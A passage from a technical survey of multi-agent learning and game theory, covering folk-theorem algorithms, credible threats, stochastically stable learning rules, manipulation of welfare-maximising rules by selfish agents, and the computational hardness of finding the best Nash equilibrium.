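FolkEgal aims for fairness, and high welfare is a by-product. In the asymmetric game, it mixes two joint policies whose payoffs to agents A and B are (32.13, 42.13) and (85, −10). The second has the higher total, but agent B would never accept −10 because it can guarantee itself 0, its security value, by standing still. The mixture with the highest total that agent B would still accept gives agent A about 74.9 and agent B nothing. FolkEgal's mixture gives both agents the same payoff, and its total is roughly half a unit lower. To maximize the total instead, a designer could use a similar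 search to find where the region of payoffs meets an agent's security value.

Both algorithms are limited to two agents because finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game with three agents is PPAD-hard. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues proved this in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2008), and showed more precisely that finding an equilibrium of a repeated game with $k+1$ agents is as hard as finding one of a one-shot game with $k$. In a two-agent game, the punisher solves a zero-sum game by linear programming, but in a three-agent game two punishers have to randomise independently against the third agent, which makes the problem nonlinear.

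Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, avoided this result by assuming that agents have limited computing power and that public-key encryption is secure. The punishers can then use their moves to exchange encrypted messages and coordinate an attack the deviator cannot predict. Under these assumptions, an efficient algorithm finds an ε-Nash equilibrium for any fixed number of agents.

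Littman and Stone, like Munoz de Cote and Littman, assume that the rules of the game are known. Jothimurugan and colleagues later removed that assumption by learning the punishments from sampled play.

### Would an agent carry out its threat?

Nash equilibrium is a weak standard for plans that depend on threats. A threat that works is never carried out, so the definition doesn't require that carrying it out be worthwhile. In the keep-or-send game, agent 1 threatens to keep forever if agent 2 ever sends. Carrying out this threat would give agent 1 a return of 4. But agent 2's policy is to keep whenever it has the move, so after a deviation agent 1 could earn 9 by sending again. If agent 2 understood this, it would have no reason to fear the threat. The joint policy is a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one.

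A milder threat fixes this. If agent 2 ever sends, both agents switch permanently to the random stationary equilibrium. That equilibrium is worth 16/3 to agent 2 from state 1, or 4 after one step of discounting. Agent 2 also gets 4 by keeping, so it gains nothing by sending. If it sends anyway, neither agent gains by abandoning the punishment, because the punishment is itself an equilibrium. Total welfare is still 15.

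Switching to an equilibrium is always a credible punishment. Permanent defection in the prisoner's dilemma is an equilibrium, so the threshold of $\gamma \ge 0.5$ still holds. But even the worst available equilibrium for agent $i$ may leave it with much more than $v_i$, which makes the threat a weaker deterrent. In 1986, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed how to make harsher threats credible. The agents punish for a limited time, and any agent that refuses to punish becomes the next target. If the agents are patient enough, this supports nearly every payoff in the folk theorem, though with more than two agents the payoffs must meet an extra condition.

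The repair is easier still when agents care about long-run averages, as in Munoz de Cote and Littman's model. The others can punish a deviator just long enough to cancel its gain, then go back to cooperating. The punishers lose nothing, because a finite spell of punishment doesn't change anyone's long-run average. Cooperation is harder to sustain over a fixed number of rounds, $H$. The gain of 0.3 from deviating in the last round is only $0.3/H$ when averaged over the whole game, but an agent that has reached the last round still stands to gain the full 0.3.

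A programmed agent's threat must still be credible if its owner can reprogram it after a deviation, because the owner could cancel a punishment that would lower the agent's own reward. If owners could never reprogram their agents, the designer could program them to cooperate and would need no equilibrium.

Agents that learn from experience respond to punishments they have suffered, without considering whether the punisher would want to carry them out. Littman and Stone tested this in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (2001) with a strategy called Godfather. It picks a pair of actions that gives both agents more than their security values and plays its own action from the pair. If the other agent doesn't play the other action, Godfather punishes it in the next round. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1, two Q-learners got about 1.2 each.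 Godfather averaged 2.95 against a Q-learner that could remember its own previous action, but only 1.38 against one without that memory, because that learner could not connect the punishment with what it had done.

The same experiments show that commitment can also lower welfare. In chicken, where each agent does best by standing firm while the other gives way, Littman and Stone tried a strategy called Bully that always stands firm. It averaged a payoff of 3.37 against the Q-learner with memory, more than Godfather's 2.95. Mutual cooperation gives the two agents a total payoff of 6, while Bully's preferred outcome gives them 5. An agent that can commit may therefore exploit a learner when it could have enforced the outcome with the higher total.

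## Noisy learning rules that settle on high-welfare outcomes

An agent running Nash-Q must observe every other agent's rewards, and FolkEgal needs the full rules of the game. In many systems, neither is available. For example, a turbine in a wind farm slows the wind that reaches the turbines behind it, but engineers lack accurate models of this effect, and a turbine can measure only its own power. From the 1990s onwards, game theorists studied which outcomes agents can reach if each follows a simple rule, knows little beyond its own payoffs and sometimes makes mistakes. In most of this work, the same agents play a one-shot game many times. They make no threats and don't plan ahead, so the relevant equilibria are those of the one-shot game.

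### A limit on learning separately

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) called a learning process uncoupled if each agent's adjustments may depend on what the other agents do but not on their payoff functions. They considered processes in which each agent's mixed strategy changes smoothly, at a rate set by all agents' current strategies. They proved that no uncoupled process of this kind converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even when the games are limited to those with a single equilibrium.

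One of their proofs uses three agents in a circle with two actions each, where every agent wants to mismatch the next one. In the only equilibrium, all three randomise evenly. Suppose an uncoupled process converges in this game and in all games with slightly different payoffs. A small change to agent 3's payoffs moves the equilibrium so that agent 1 plays its first action with probability 0.51, while the others stay at 0.5. Agent 1 must stop adjusting at this new equilibrium. But its adjustments can't depend on agent 3's payoffs, so it must also stop at 0.51 in the original game, where the equilibrium is 0.5.

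The same argument applies to each agent, so no agent corrects its own small errors. The matrix that describes how small errors grow or shrink therefore has zeros on its diagonal, and its eigenvalues add up to zero. This rules out the kind of stable convergence Hart and Mas-Colell require, because every eigenvalue would need a negative real part.

The theorem still allows uncoupled processes to converge to correlated equilibria, and to Nash equilibria in special families such as two-agent zero-sum games. Some stay close to a Nash equilibrium most of the time but keep leaving it. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that agents who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium with certainty if one exists. When there are several pure equilibria, a designer who cares about welfare also needs to know which one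 the agents will reach.

### Stochastic stability

Suppose agents usually respond well to what the others are doing but make mistakes at a small rate $\eta$. Without mistakes, play can stay at any equilibrium where every agent would lose by switching. Mistakes eventually move play away from every such equilibrium, and the share of time it spends at each one settles to a fixed value. As $\eta$ goes to zero, some of these shares also go to zero, and the outcomes that keep a positive share are called stochastically stable. Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced the idea in 1990. In 1993, Young and, separately, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob used it to study which equilibrium a population of error-prone agents would settle on.

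The calculation gives each transition a resistance, which is $r$ if the transition's probability shrinks in proportion to $\eta^r$. A transition that needs no mistake has resistance 0, and one that needs two independent mistakes, each with probability $\eta$, has resistance 2. The resistance of a path is the sum of the resistances of its transitions, because their probabilities multiply.

A tree rooted at an outcome $z$ is a set of transitions, one out of every other outcome, that leads to $z$ from anywhere. The stochastic potential of $z$ is the lowest total resistance of any tree rooted at $z$. Young proved that the stochastically stable outcomes are those with the lowest stochastic potential. This holds because an outcome's long-run share of time is proportional to a sum over all the trees rooted at it, where each tree contributes the product of its transition probabilities. As $\eta$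 shrinks, the tree with the lowest resistance dominates the sum.

### Log-linear learning

The best-known noisy rule is log-linear learning. At each step, one agent chosen at random revises its action while the others repeat theirs. In the notation of Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which extends such rules to games with states, agent $i$ chooses action $a_i$ with probability

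$$\frac{\eta^{-u_i(a_i,\, a_{-i})}}{\sum_{b} \eta^{-u_i(b,\, a_{-i})}},$$

where $b$ ranges over the agent's actions. An action that pays 1 less than another is $\eta$ times as likely. As $\eta$ goes to zero, the agent almost always chooses its best response.

In a potential game, when any single agent deviates, one function $\phi$ of the joint action changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. Under the rule, the long-run share of time spent at joint action $a$ is proportional to $\eta^{-\phi(a)}$, so the stochastically stable outcomes are those with the highest potential.

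The stag hunt from the first section is a potential game, and we can set $\phi = 0$ at the two mismatched outcomes. An agent that moves from Hare to Stag against a stag hunter gains 1, so $\phi$ is 1 at Stag/Stag. An agent that moves from Stag to Hare against a hare hunter gains 3, so $\phi$ is 3 at Hare/Hare. With $\eta = 0.1$, the agents spend about 99% of the time at Hare/Hare and 1% at Stag/Stag, although Stag/Stag has the higher total welfare.

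Comparing resistances gives the same answer. To leave Stag/Stag, one agent must make a mistake that lowers its payoff by 1, after which the other agent's best response is Hare. To leave Hare/Hare, one agent must make a mistake that lowers its payoff by 3. The lowest-resistance tree rooted at Hare/Hare therefore has a total resistance of 1, compared with 3 for the one rooted at Stag/Stag. The rule depends only on how much payoff an agent loses by making a lone mistake, and this loss is larger at Hare/Hare.

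*Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (November 2026) studies the same conflict between high payoffs and safety among agents that share a payoff table but differ in their attitudes to risk.

Log-linear learning maximises welfare if the potential and the total welfare peak at the same joint action. A designer can arrange this by setting each agent's reward to its marginal contribution, the difference between the system's total output with and without that agent. Marden, Young and Pao (2011) pointed out in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* that calculating this for a wind farm requires a model of the airflow, which engineers lack.

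### Content and discontent agents

Marden, Young and Pao proposed a rule that maximises total welfare without needing a potential function or a model. An agent uses only its own past actions and payoffs, which makes the rule completely uncoupled. Payoffs must be at least 0 and less than 1. Each agent keeps a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and a mood, either content or discontent. Every round has two stages.

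1. **Choosing an action.** A content agent repeats its benchmark action with probability $1 - \eta^c$, where $c$ is a constant at least as large as the number of agents $n$. Otherwise it experiments with another action chosen at random. A discontent agent picks any of its actions with equal probability.
2. **Updating the mood.** A content agent whose action and payoff both match its benchmarks stays as it is. In every other case, the agent takes its latest action and payoff $u_i$ as its new benchmarks. It then becomes (or stays) content with probability $\eta^{1-u_i}$, and is discontent otherwise.

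When all agents are content and their benchmark payoffs match their benchmark actions, nothing changes until one of them experiments, which has resistance $c$. The experiment changes another agent's payoff and usually makes that agent discontent. The discontent agent then chooses actions at random, which makes others discontent, until every agent is.

The search ends when all the agents become content with the same joint action $a$. They do so independently, so the probabilities multiply:

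$$\prod_i \eta^{1-u_i(a)} = \eta^{\,n - W(a)}.$$

Multiplying the agents' probabilities adds their payoffs in the exponent, although no agent ever learns what the others receive. The resistance of settling at $a$ is $n - W(a)$, which is lowest where total welfare is highest.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, mutual cooperation gives each agent 0.5, mutual defection gives each 0.2, and a lone defector gets 0.8 while the cooperator gets nothing. With $c = 2$, leaving any settled outcome has resistance 2. A tree rooted at one settled outcome therefore has a total resistance of 6 for leaving the other three, plus the resistance of settling.

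| Root of the tree | Resistance of settling | Stochastic potential |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 7.0 |
| One agent defects | 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 | 7.2 |
| Mutual defection | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 7.6 |
| All discontent | none | 8.0 |

The rule selects mutual cooperation, which isn't an equilibrium. An agent that experiments with defection gets 0.8, but it becomes content with that payoff only with probability $\eta^{0.2}$. Its partner, whose payoff falls to 0, almost always becomes discontent and starts acting at random. The rule suits a wind farm, whose owner programs every turbine and wants the most total power, but an agent that is free to change its rule has a reason to do so.

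The guarantee requires the game to be interdependent: whatever the current joint action, any group of agents that leaves somebody out can change the payoff of at least one agent outside it. Without this condition, discontent may fail to spread. Marden and colleagues give an example in which the row agent's payoff depends only on its own action:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |
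| **B** | 0.25, 0 | 0.25, 0.75 |

B/B has the highest total, 1.0, but A/A is stochastically stable with a total of 0.75. The column agent cannot disturb a row agent that is content with A.

The stag hunt above also fails the interdependence condition. A hare hunter gets 3 whatever its partner does, so its partner's experiments don't affect a content hare hunter. Moving from Hare/Hare to Stag/Stag requires both agents to experiment, but a single experiment at Stag/Stag makes both discontent. With payoffs scaled to between 0 and 1, the tree calculation selects Hare/Hare. In the version that Christianos and colleagues use, a hare hunter's payoff does depend on its partner, so the game is interdependent and the rule selects Stag/Stag.

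Any game in which no agent gets the same payoff from two different joint actions is interdependent. Even a tiny difference is enough because a content agent checks for exact equality. If payoffs were noisy, this check would be a problem because random fluctuations would keep pushing agents out of the content state.

### Selecting the best pure equilibrium

Pradelski and Young (2010), in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, designed a related rule that selects an equilibrium whenever the game has a pure equilibrium, in which no agent randomises. A content agent experiments with probability $\eta$. It keeps the new action only if its payoff rises, and then with probability $\eta^{G(\Delta u)}$, where $\Delta u$ is the gain. A discontent agent tries actions at random and accepts one with probability $\eta^{F(u)}$, where $u$ is the payoff. $F$ and $G$ are decreasing, so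 agents are more likely to accept higher payoffs and larger gains.

The rule has two further moods for an agent whose payoff changes because of another agent. If a content agent's payoff falls while it is playing its benchmark action, it becomes watchful, and a second low payoff makes it discontent. If its payoff rises, it becomes hopeful, and a second high payoff makes it content with a higher benchmark. Another agent's experiment can therefore make it discontent only if that agent keeps playing the new action.

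These details make pure equilibria harder to leave than other settled outcomes. At a pure equilibrium, no experiment raises the experimenter's payoff, so leaving takes two experiments and has resistance 2. At any other settled outcome, some agent can gain by experimenting once, so leaving has resistance $1 + G(\Delta u)$. Pradelski and Young keep $G$ below $1/2$ and $F$ below $1/(2n)$, so the resistance is below 1.5 for leaving a non-equilibrium outcome and below 0.5 for settling anywhere from the all-discontent state. Differences in the resistance to settling are too small to outweigh the extra stability of equilibria, but they determine which equilibrium the rule selects. If $F$ is linear and the same for every agent, the rule selects the pure equilibrium with the highest total welfare.

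Pradelski and Young tested the rule by hand on a coordination game in which two agents get 40 each at A/A and 50 each at B/B. If their actions differ, the agent playing A gets 30 and the one playing B gets 10. A/A is risk-dominant, like Hare/Hare in the stag hunt. With their choice of $F$ and $G$, leaving either equilibrium has resistance 2, but settling has resistance 0.12 at A/A and 0.10 at B/B, so the rule selects B/B.

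| Rule | What it selects | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear learning | Highest potential, in potential games | Mutual defection, welfare 0.4 | A/A, welfare 80 |
| Pradelski and Young | Best pure equilibrium, if one exists | Mutual defection, welfare 0.4 | B/B, welfare 100 |
| Marden and colleagues | Highest total welfare | Mutual cooperation, welfare 1.0 | B/B, welfare 100 |

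Both of the mood-based rules need interdependence. Pradelski and Young's also ignores mixed equilibria, even if one has higher welfare than every pure equilibrium.

If the game has no pure equilibrium, Pradelski and Young's rule trades welfare against stability. With linear $F$ and $G$ of slopes $-\alpha$ and $-\beta$, it selects the joint action that maximises

$$\alpha\, W(a) - \beta\, S(a),$$

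where $S(a)$ is the most that any agent could gain by deviating alone. This is also the smallest tolerance ε at which $a$ is an ε-Nash equilibrium. One of their examples has these values:

| Joint action | Payoffs | Welfare $W$ | Largest gain $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/A | 30, 30 | 60 | 10 |
| A/B | 0, 40 | 40 | 10 |
| B/A | 24, 23 | 47 | 6 |
| B/B | 10, 20 | 30 | 3 |

The rule selects A/A when $\alpha = \beta$, B/A when $\beta/\alpha$ is between 3.25 and about 5.7, and B/B above that. B/B has the lowest welfare but gives players the least reason to deviate. By setting these slopes, a designer chooses how much welfare to give up for each unit of stability, without fixing ε in advance.

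Under both mood-based rules, doubling one agent's payoffs makes that agent count twice as much in the total, so the designer must decide how to compare payoffs between agents. An agent that can rescale its own payoffs can increase its influence.

### When one agent follows a different rule

These guarantees assume that every agent follows the prescribed rule. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) examines what happens under the rule of Marden, Young and Pao when just one agent doesn't follow it.

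The first case is a confused agent, which always acts at random. Its actions keep changing the other agents' payoffs, so as $\eta$ goes to zero, those agents are almost always discontent and all joint actions are played equally often. In the prisoner's dilemma, average welfare falls from 1.0 to 0.75.

A stubborn agent always plays the same action. If it always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, its partner learns to defect, because a payoff of 0.8 is better than 0.5. Total welfare then falls to 0.8, even though the stubborn agent plays its part of the best joint action.

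A stubborn agent can also harm the others' joint welfare by breaking interdependence. In a three-agent example, agent 3 always plays B, which leaves agents 1 and 2 with these payoffs:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 0, 0.1 | 0, 0.9 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Agents 1 and 2 would get the highest total, 0.9, at A/B. But agent 1's payoff now depends only on its own action, so it learns to play B, and their total falls to 0.2.

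No other completely uncoupled rule can solve this problem in every interdependent game. Shah and Marden proved this by changing agent 2's payoff of 0.9 in the example to 0, so that agent 1 should now play B. But agent 1 sees a payoff of 0 from A and 0.1 from B in both versions, so it cannot tell them apart. Any rule that makes agent 1 play A in the original game also makes it play A in the changed game.

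A self-interested agent can bias the search in its own favour as well as disrupt it. Shah and Marden added a parameter $b$ to the rule, so that an agent becomes content with probability $\eta^{b(1-u_i)}$. If one agent's $b$ is twice everyone else's, the rule gives its payoff double weight. In the prisoner's dilemma, the weighted total is then 1.5 for mutual cooperation, but 1.6 if the favoured agent defects and gets 0.8 while its partner cooperates and gets nothing.

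This method stops working if the others already use $b = 1$, the highest value allowed. Always defecting doesn't work either, because the partner then learns to defect too. Shah and Marden therefore designed a selfish rule whose user never experiments when content but sometimes becomes discontent for no outside reason. In their example, becoming discontent has a resistance of about 1.5 when the selfish agent gets 0.8 and only 0.24 when it gets 0.5. The selfish agent soon abandons mutual cooperation, and its random actions keep restarting the search for both agents until the partner becomes content with a payoff of 0. Shah and Marden proved that this rule gives its user its highest possible payoff in every interdependent game if the others follow the original rule.

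Finally, they prove that for every completely uncoupled rule that maximises welfare in all interdependent games, there is a game in which some agent gains by switching to another completely uncoupled rule. In the proof, one agent in the prisoner's dilemma follows the original rule but replaces its real payoffs with false ones before applying the rule.

| True payoff | Payoff the agent uses |
|---|---|
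| 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 |

The agents then behave as they would in a game with these false payoffs. The total payoff in that game is 0.52 for mutual cooperation and 0.9 when the cheating agent defects alone, so the rule leads to the second outcome and the cheating agent gets 0.8 instead of 0.5. If both agents cheat this way, the apparent total for mutual cooperation is only 0.04, and play settles on outcomes where one agent defects alone.

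Pradelski and Young's rule falls outside this theorem because it doesn't maximise welfare in every game. An agent can still exaggerate the payoffs of its favourite equilibrium, but a distortion that preserves the order of its payoffs leaves the pure equilibria unchanged. Pradelski and Young also proved that their rule selects a pure equilibrium when agents use different acceptance functions, provided these stay within the same limits. Within those limits, an agent that distorts its payoffs can change which equilibrium the others reach, but it can't keep them at an outcome they would gain by leaving. This protection against cheating can reduce welfare, since the rule selects mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

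### How long the rules take

Stochastic stability describes the limit as mistakes become infinitely rare, which can be far from any usable setting. In the prisoner's dilemma, under the rule of Marden, Young and Pao with $c = 2$, each outcome with a lone defector is about $\eta^{0.2}$ times as common as mutual cooperation. With $\eta = 10^{-5}$, the agents cooperate roughly 83% of the time, but the average wait for an experiment at a settled outcome is 5 billion rounds. Agents that start out content with mutual defection would wait that long on average before they began to search. Raising the share of time spent cooperating to 98% requires $\eta = 10^{-10}$, which increases the average wait to $5 \times 10^{19}$ rounds. The constant $c$ must be at least the number of agents, so adding agents makes experiments even rarer.

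Some of this slowness is unavoidable. Pradelski and Young cite proofs by Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour, and by Yakov Babichenko, that the time uncoupled learning takes to reach a Nash equilibrium or a Pareto-optimal outcome can grow exponentially with the size of the game. Pradelski and Young left open whether a moderate rate of experiments would bring their rule close to an equilibrium quickly in some classes of games. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) also uses stochastic stability to describe long-run play, in a framework where agents respond to beliefs that they occasionally revise.

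Convergence guarantees are better for log-linear learning. *Finite-time convergence to an $\epsilon$-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) gives the first finite-time guarantees for all potential games, with a convergence time that grows only polynomially in $1/\epsilon$. These guarantees also hold when agents have limited feedback or noisy payoffs. Here $\epsilon$ measures the distance from the highest potential, so in the stag hunt the guarantee is that agents reach Hare/Hare sooner.

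A little communication speeds up the search for high welfare. In the 2025 algorithm by Kiremitci and colleagues, each agent sends one bit per round to signal whether it is satisfied. The algorithm finds the joint action with the highest welfare in any finite game, even if the game is not interdependent. Its expected regret, the total welfare lost compared with playing that joint action from the start, grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. But each agent computes its bit from payoffs that no other agent sees, so it can still cheat by using the false payoffs from Shah and Marden's proof.

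## Why the best Nash equilibrium is hard to find

The agents in the previous section learn slowly, partly because they know little beyond their own payoffs. But finding the equilibrium with the highest welfare is hard even for a computer that has the whole payoff table. Most proofs of this hardness concern one-shot games between two agents with $n$ actions each.

The best Nash equilibrium is hard to find because agents can randomise, and any subset of an agent's actions might be the right one to mix. Pure equilibria are easier to search. If two agents have 100 actions each, the payoff table has 10,000 cells, and testing a cell means comparing it with the 198 others that can be reached when one agent changes its action. About two million comparisons are enough to find the best pure equilibrium or show that none exists.

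### Turning a graph into a game

*Nash and Correlated Equilibria* (Gilboa and Zemel, 1989) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has a Nash equilibrium that gives every agent at least a certain payoff, although the same question is easy for correlated equilibria. The proof uses the fact that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network contains a clique of $k$ points, which is a set of $k$ points that are all linked to one another.

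A simple game can encode this problem in its payoffs. Each agent either picks a point in the network or tries to guess which point the other agent picked.

| What the agents do | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Both pick the same point | 2 each |
| They pick two linked points | 1 each |
| They pick two points without a link | 0 each |
| One agent guesses the other's point correctly | $k+1$ for the guesser, $-(k+1)$ for the other |
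| One agent guesses wrongly, or both guess | 0 each |

Suppose the network has a clique of $k$ points and both agents pick evenly among them. They match with probability $1/k$ and otherwise pick linked points, so each earns $1 + 1/k$ on average. A guess is correct with probability $1/k$ and also earns $(k+1)/k = 1 + 1/k$ on average. Picking a point outside the clique earns at most 1. Neither agent can gain by deviating, so this is an equilibrium with total welfare $2(1 + 1/k)$.

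No equilibrium reaches that total without a clique of $k$ points. The agents would get more by matching more often, but an agent that picks one point with probability above $1/k$ gives the other a reason to guess, so in equilibrium they match with probability at most $1/k$. To reach the total, both must spread their picks evenly over the same $k$ points and never pick two unlinked points. An efficient algorithm for finding the best equilibrium would therefore also solve the clique problem efficiently.

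Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, designed a game in which the agents get nothing if they don't reach one of the good equilibria. The game encodes a logical formula with $n$ true-or-false variables. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "$x$ or not $y$", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of values makes every clause true. Each agent either names a literal (a variable or its negation), a variable or a clause, or plays a safe action $f$.

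- Two literals pay 1 each, unless they contradict each other.
- Naming a variable pays 2 against a literal of any other variable and $2-n$ against one of its own literals.
- Naming a clause pays 2 against a literal that is not in the clause and $2-n$ against one that is.
- The safe action pays 1 against anything except itself, and 0 against itself.
- An agent gets −2 in every other case.

If an assignment makes the whole formula true, both agents can name its $n$ literals with equal probability, and each gets 1. Naming a variable would then pay

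$$\frac{1}{n}(2-n) + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot 2 = 1,$$

which is no improvement. Naming a clause pays at most 1 as well, because at least one of its literals is in the assignment. If the assignment left a clause false, an agent could name that clause and get 2, so the joint policy would not be an equilibrium.

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the only other equilibrium is for both agents to play $f$ and get 0. The best total welfare at equilibrium is therefore 2 if some assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. Finding an exact equilibrium guaranteed to have at least 1% of the best equilibrium's welfare is NP-hard, since it would distinguish these two cases. Deciding whether a game has more than one equilibrium is also NP-hard, so a designer may not be able to tell whether there is a selection problem.

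### Finding any equilibrium and finding the best one

Finding any Nash equilibrium of a two-agent game is PPAD-complete, but it is probably easier than finding the best one. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, says the difference arises because every game has an equilibrium and anyone can check one quickly.

Finding an equilibrium, not necessarily the best one, is probably not NP-hard. If it were, a computer could turn every logical formula into a game whose equilibria show whether the formula has a satisfying assignment. For a formula without one, an equilibrium would be a short, easily checked proof that none exists, and most researchers doubt that all such formulas have such proofs.

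The argument does not apply to the best equilibrium. A game may have no equilibrium with a total welfare of 2, and there is no quick general way to show that an equilibrium with a lower total is the best.

### Approximate equilibria with small supports

These proofs depend on the equilibrium being exact. In Conitzer and Sandholm's game, an agent gains 1 by naming a false clause, and payoffs span a range of $n$, the number of variables in the formula. With 100 variables, the gain is 1% of the range, so a tolerance of 1% would let the agents keep playing an assignment that leaves a clause false.

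Researchers studying approximate equilibria usually scale each agent's payoffs to between 0 and 1 so that a tolerance ε has the same meaning in every game. Under this convention, *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies* (Lipton, Markakis and Mehta, 2003) proved that for every Nash equilibrium there is an ε-Nash equilibrium with nearly the same payoffs in which each agent randomises over a short list of actions.

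The proof works by sampling. Take the best Nash equilibrium and draw $k$ actions at random from each agent's mixed strategy. Each agent then plays its draws with equal probability, so an action that came up three times gets probability $3/k$. The payoff of any one action against the other agent's list is an average of $k$ independent draws. The chance that this average is too high by ε/2 or more is at most $e^{-k\varepsilon^2/2}$. There are $2n$ actions to check, and the agents' own payoffs must also stay close to their original values. If

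$$k \ge \frac{12 \ln n}{\varepsilon^2},$$

the probabilities of all these errors add up to less than 1. At least one pair of lists must therefore avoid every error.

An algorithm can find such a pair without knowing the original equilibrium. It tries every pair of lists, discards those that are not ε-Nash equilibria and keeps the one with the highest welfare. At least one of the remaining pairs gives each agent a payoff within ε of its payoff in the best Nash equilibrium, so the total welfare of the pair it keeps is at most 2ε lower than in that equilibrium.

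The search takes $n^{O(\ln n/\varepsilon^2)}$ steps. This is quasi-polynomial time, because the exponent grows with the logarithm of $n$. Leaving out the constants, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$ for 1,000 actions, compared with about $10^{301}$ for the exponential $2^n$.

The constants matter in small games. For $n = 100$ and ε = 0.1, the bound gives $12 \times 4.605/0.01$, or 5,527 draws per agent. That is 55 times the number of actions, so the theorem does not guarantee a small support. The algorithm would have to test about $10^{430}$ pairs of lists. An exact search would be faster but still infeasible, since it would go through roughly $10^{60}$ pairs of action subsets and use two linear programs to find the best equilibrium for each pair. At ε = 0.1, the number of draws falls below the number of actions only when each agent has more than about 11,200 actions.

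The logarithm in the bound comes from the need to guard against every deviation. Lipton and colleagues showed that if the agents could make a binding agreement not to deviate, $5/\varepsilon^2$ draws would be enough to approximate their payoffs, whatever the number of actions. For ε = 0.1, that is 500 draws.

### The planted clique problem

The sampling result means that finding a near-best ε-Nash equilibrium for a fixed ε is unlikely to be NP-hard. If it were, every problem with quickly checkable solutions would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm. Researchers therefore had to rely on assumptions other than P ≠ NP to show that no efficient algorithm exists.

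The planted clique problem concerns random networks of $n$ points in which each pair has a link with probability 1/2. The largest clique in such a network has at most about $2\log_2 n$ points, or 40 when $n$ is a million. Somebody then turns a larger secret set of points into a clique by adding all the missing links among them, and the task is to find that set. Exhaustive search can do this in quasi-polynomial time. The efficient algorithms known by 2011 needed a clique of around $\sqrt{n}$ points, or 1,000 when $n$ is a million. A planted clique of 100 points would be much larger than any other in that network but too small for those algorithms to find.

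*How hard is it to approximate the best Nash equilibrium?* (Hazan and Krauthgamer, 2011) proved that, for some small fixed ε, an efficient algorithm for finding an ε-Nash equilibrium with near-best welfare could be used to find planted cliques of logarithmic size. *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (Austrin, Braverman and Chlamtáč, 2011) extended this result to every ε below 1/2.

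In their game, each agent picks either a point in the network or one of many traps. A trap is a random list of points.

| What the agents do | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| They pick the same point or two linked points | $\alpha$ each |
| They pick two points without a link | 0 each |
| One agent picks a trap and the other a point on its list | 1 for the trapper, 0 for the other |
| One agent picks a trap and the other a point not on its list | 0 each |
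| Both pick traps | At most 1/2 each |

If both agents pick uniformly at random from the planted clique, each gets $\alpha$. A typical trap lists only a small share of the clique's points, so neither agent gains by setting one. But there are enough traps that, for any very small set of points, some trap almost certainly lists them all. If one agent usually picked from such a set, the other would gain by setting that trap.

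In a near-best ε-Nash equilibrium, both agents must therefore spread their picks over many points, and most of the pairs they pick must be linked. An algorithm can use their mixed strategies to extract two sets of points where at least 5/9 of the pairs between the sets are linked, compared with about half in a random network. These sets are enough to reconstruct the hidden clique.

The limit of 1/2 also follows from the payoffs. A successful trap produces a total welfare of 1, so $\alpha$ must be above 1/2 for the clique to give the highest total. A trap gives at most 1, so it deters an agent with tolerance ε only if $\alpha + \varepsilon$ is below 1. Both conditions can hold only if ε is below 1/2. For ε = 1/2, Austrin and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm that finds an approximate equilibrium with at least as much welfare as the best exact one.

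Finding any approximate equilibrium, regardless of its welfare, is easier. In 2008, Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis found an efficient algorithm for ε = 0.3393, and in 2022 Argyrios Deligkas, Michail Fasoulakis and Evangelos Markakis found one for every ε above 1/3. For ε between 1/3 and 1/2, the problem is therefore hard because of the high-welfare requirement.

### The exponential time hypothesis

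The exponential time hypothesis is a more widely used assumption. It holds that deciding whether a logical formula with at most three literals per clause can be satisfied takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Braverman, Ko and Weinstein (2015), in *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium in n^o(logn)-time breaks the exponential time hypothesis*, used it to show that, for some small ε, the search by Lipton and colleagues is close to the fastest possible way to find a near-best equilibrium.

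The proof turns a formula of size $m$ into a game with roughly $n = 2^{\sqrt{m}}$ actions. A formula of size 100 gives about 1,024 actions, and $n^{\log_2 n}$ is then $1{,}024^{10} = 2^{100}$. An algorithm that solved the game much faster than $n^{\log n}$ would therefore solve the formula much faster than $2^m$, which the hypothesis rules out.

An intermediate step is a cooperative game in which a referee sends each of two players a random question about the formula, and the players win if their separate answers are consistent. The final game has no referee to choose the questions, so a zero-sum side game makes the players cover all of them about equally often, much as the traps force agents to spread their picks.

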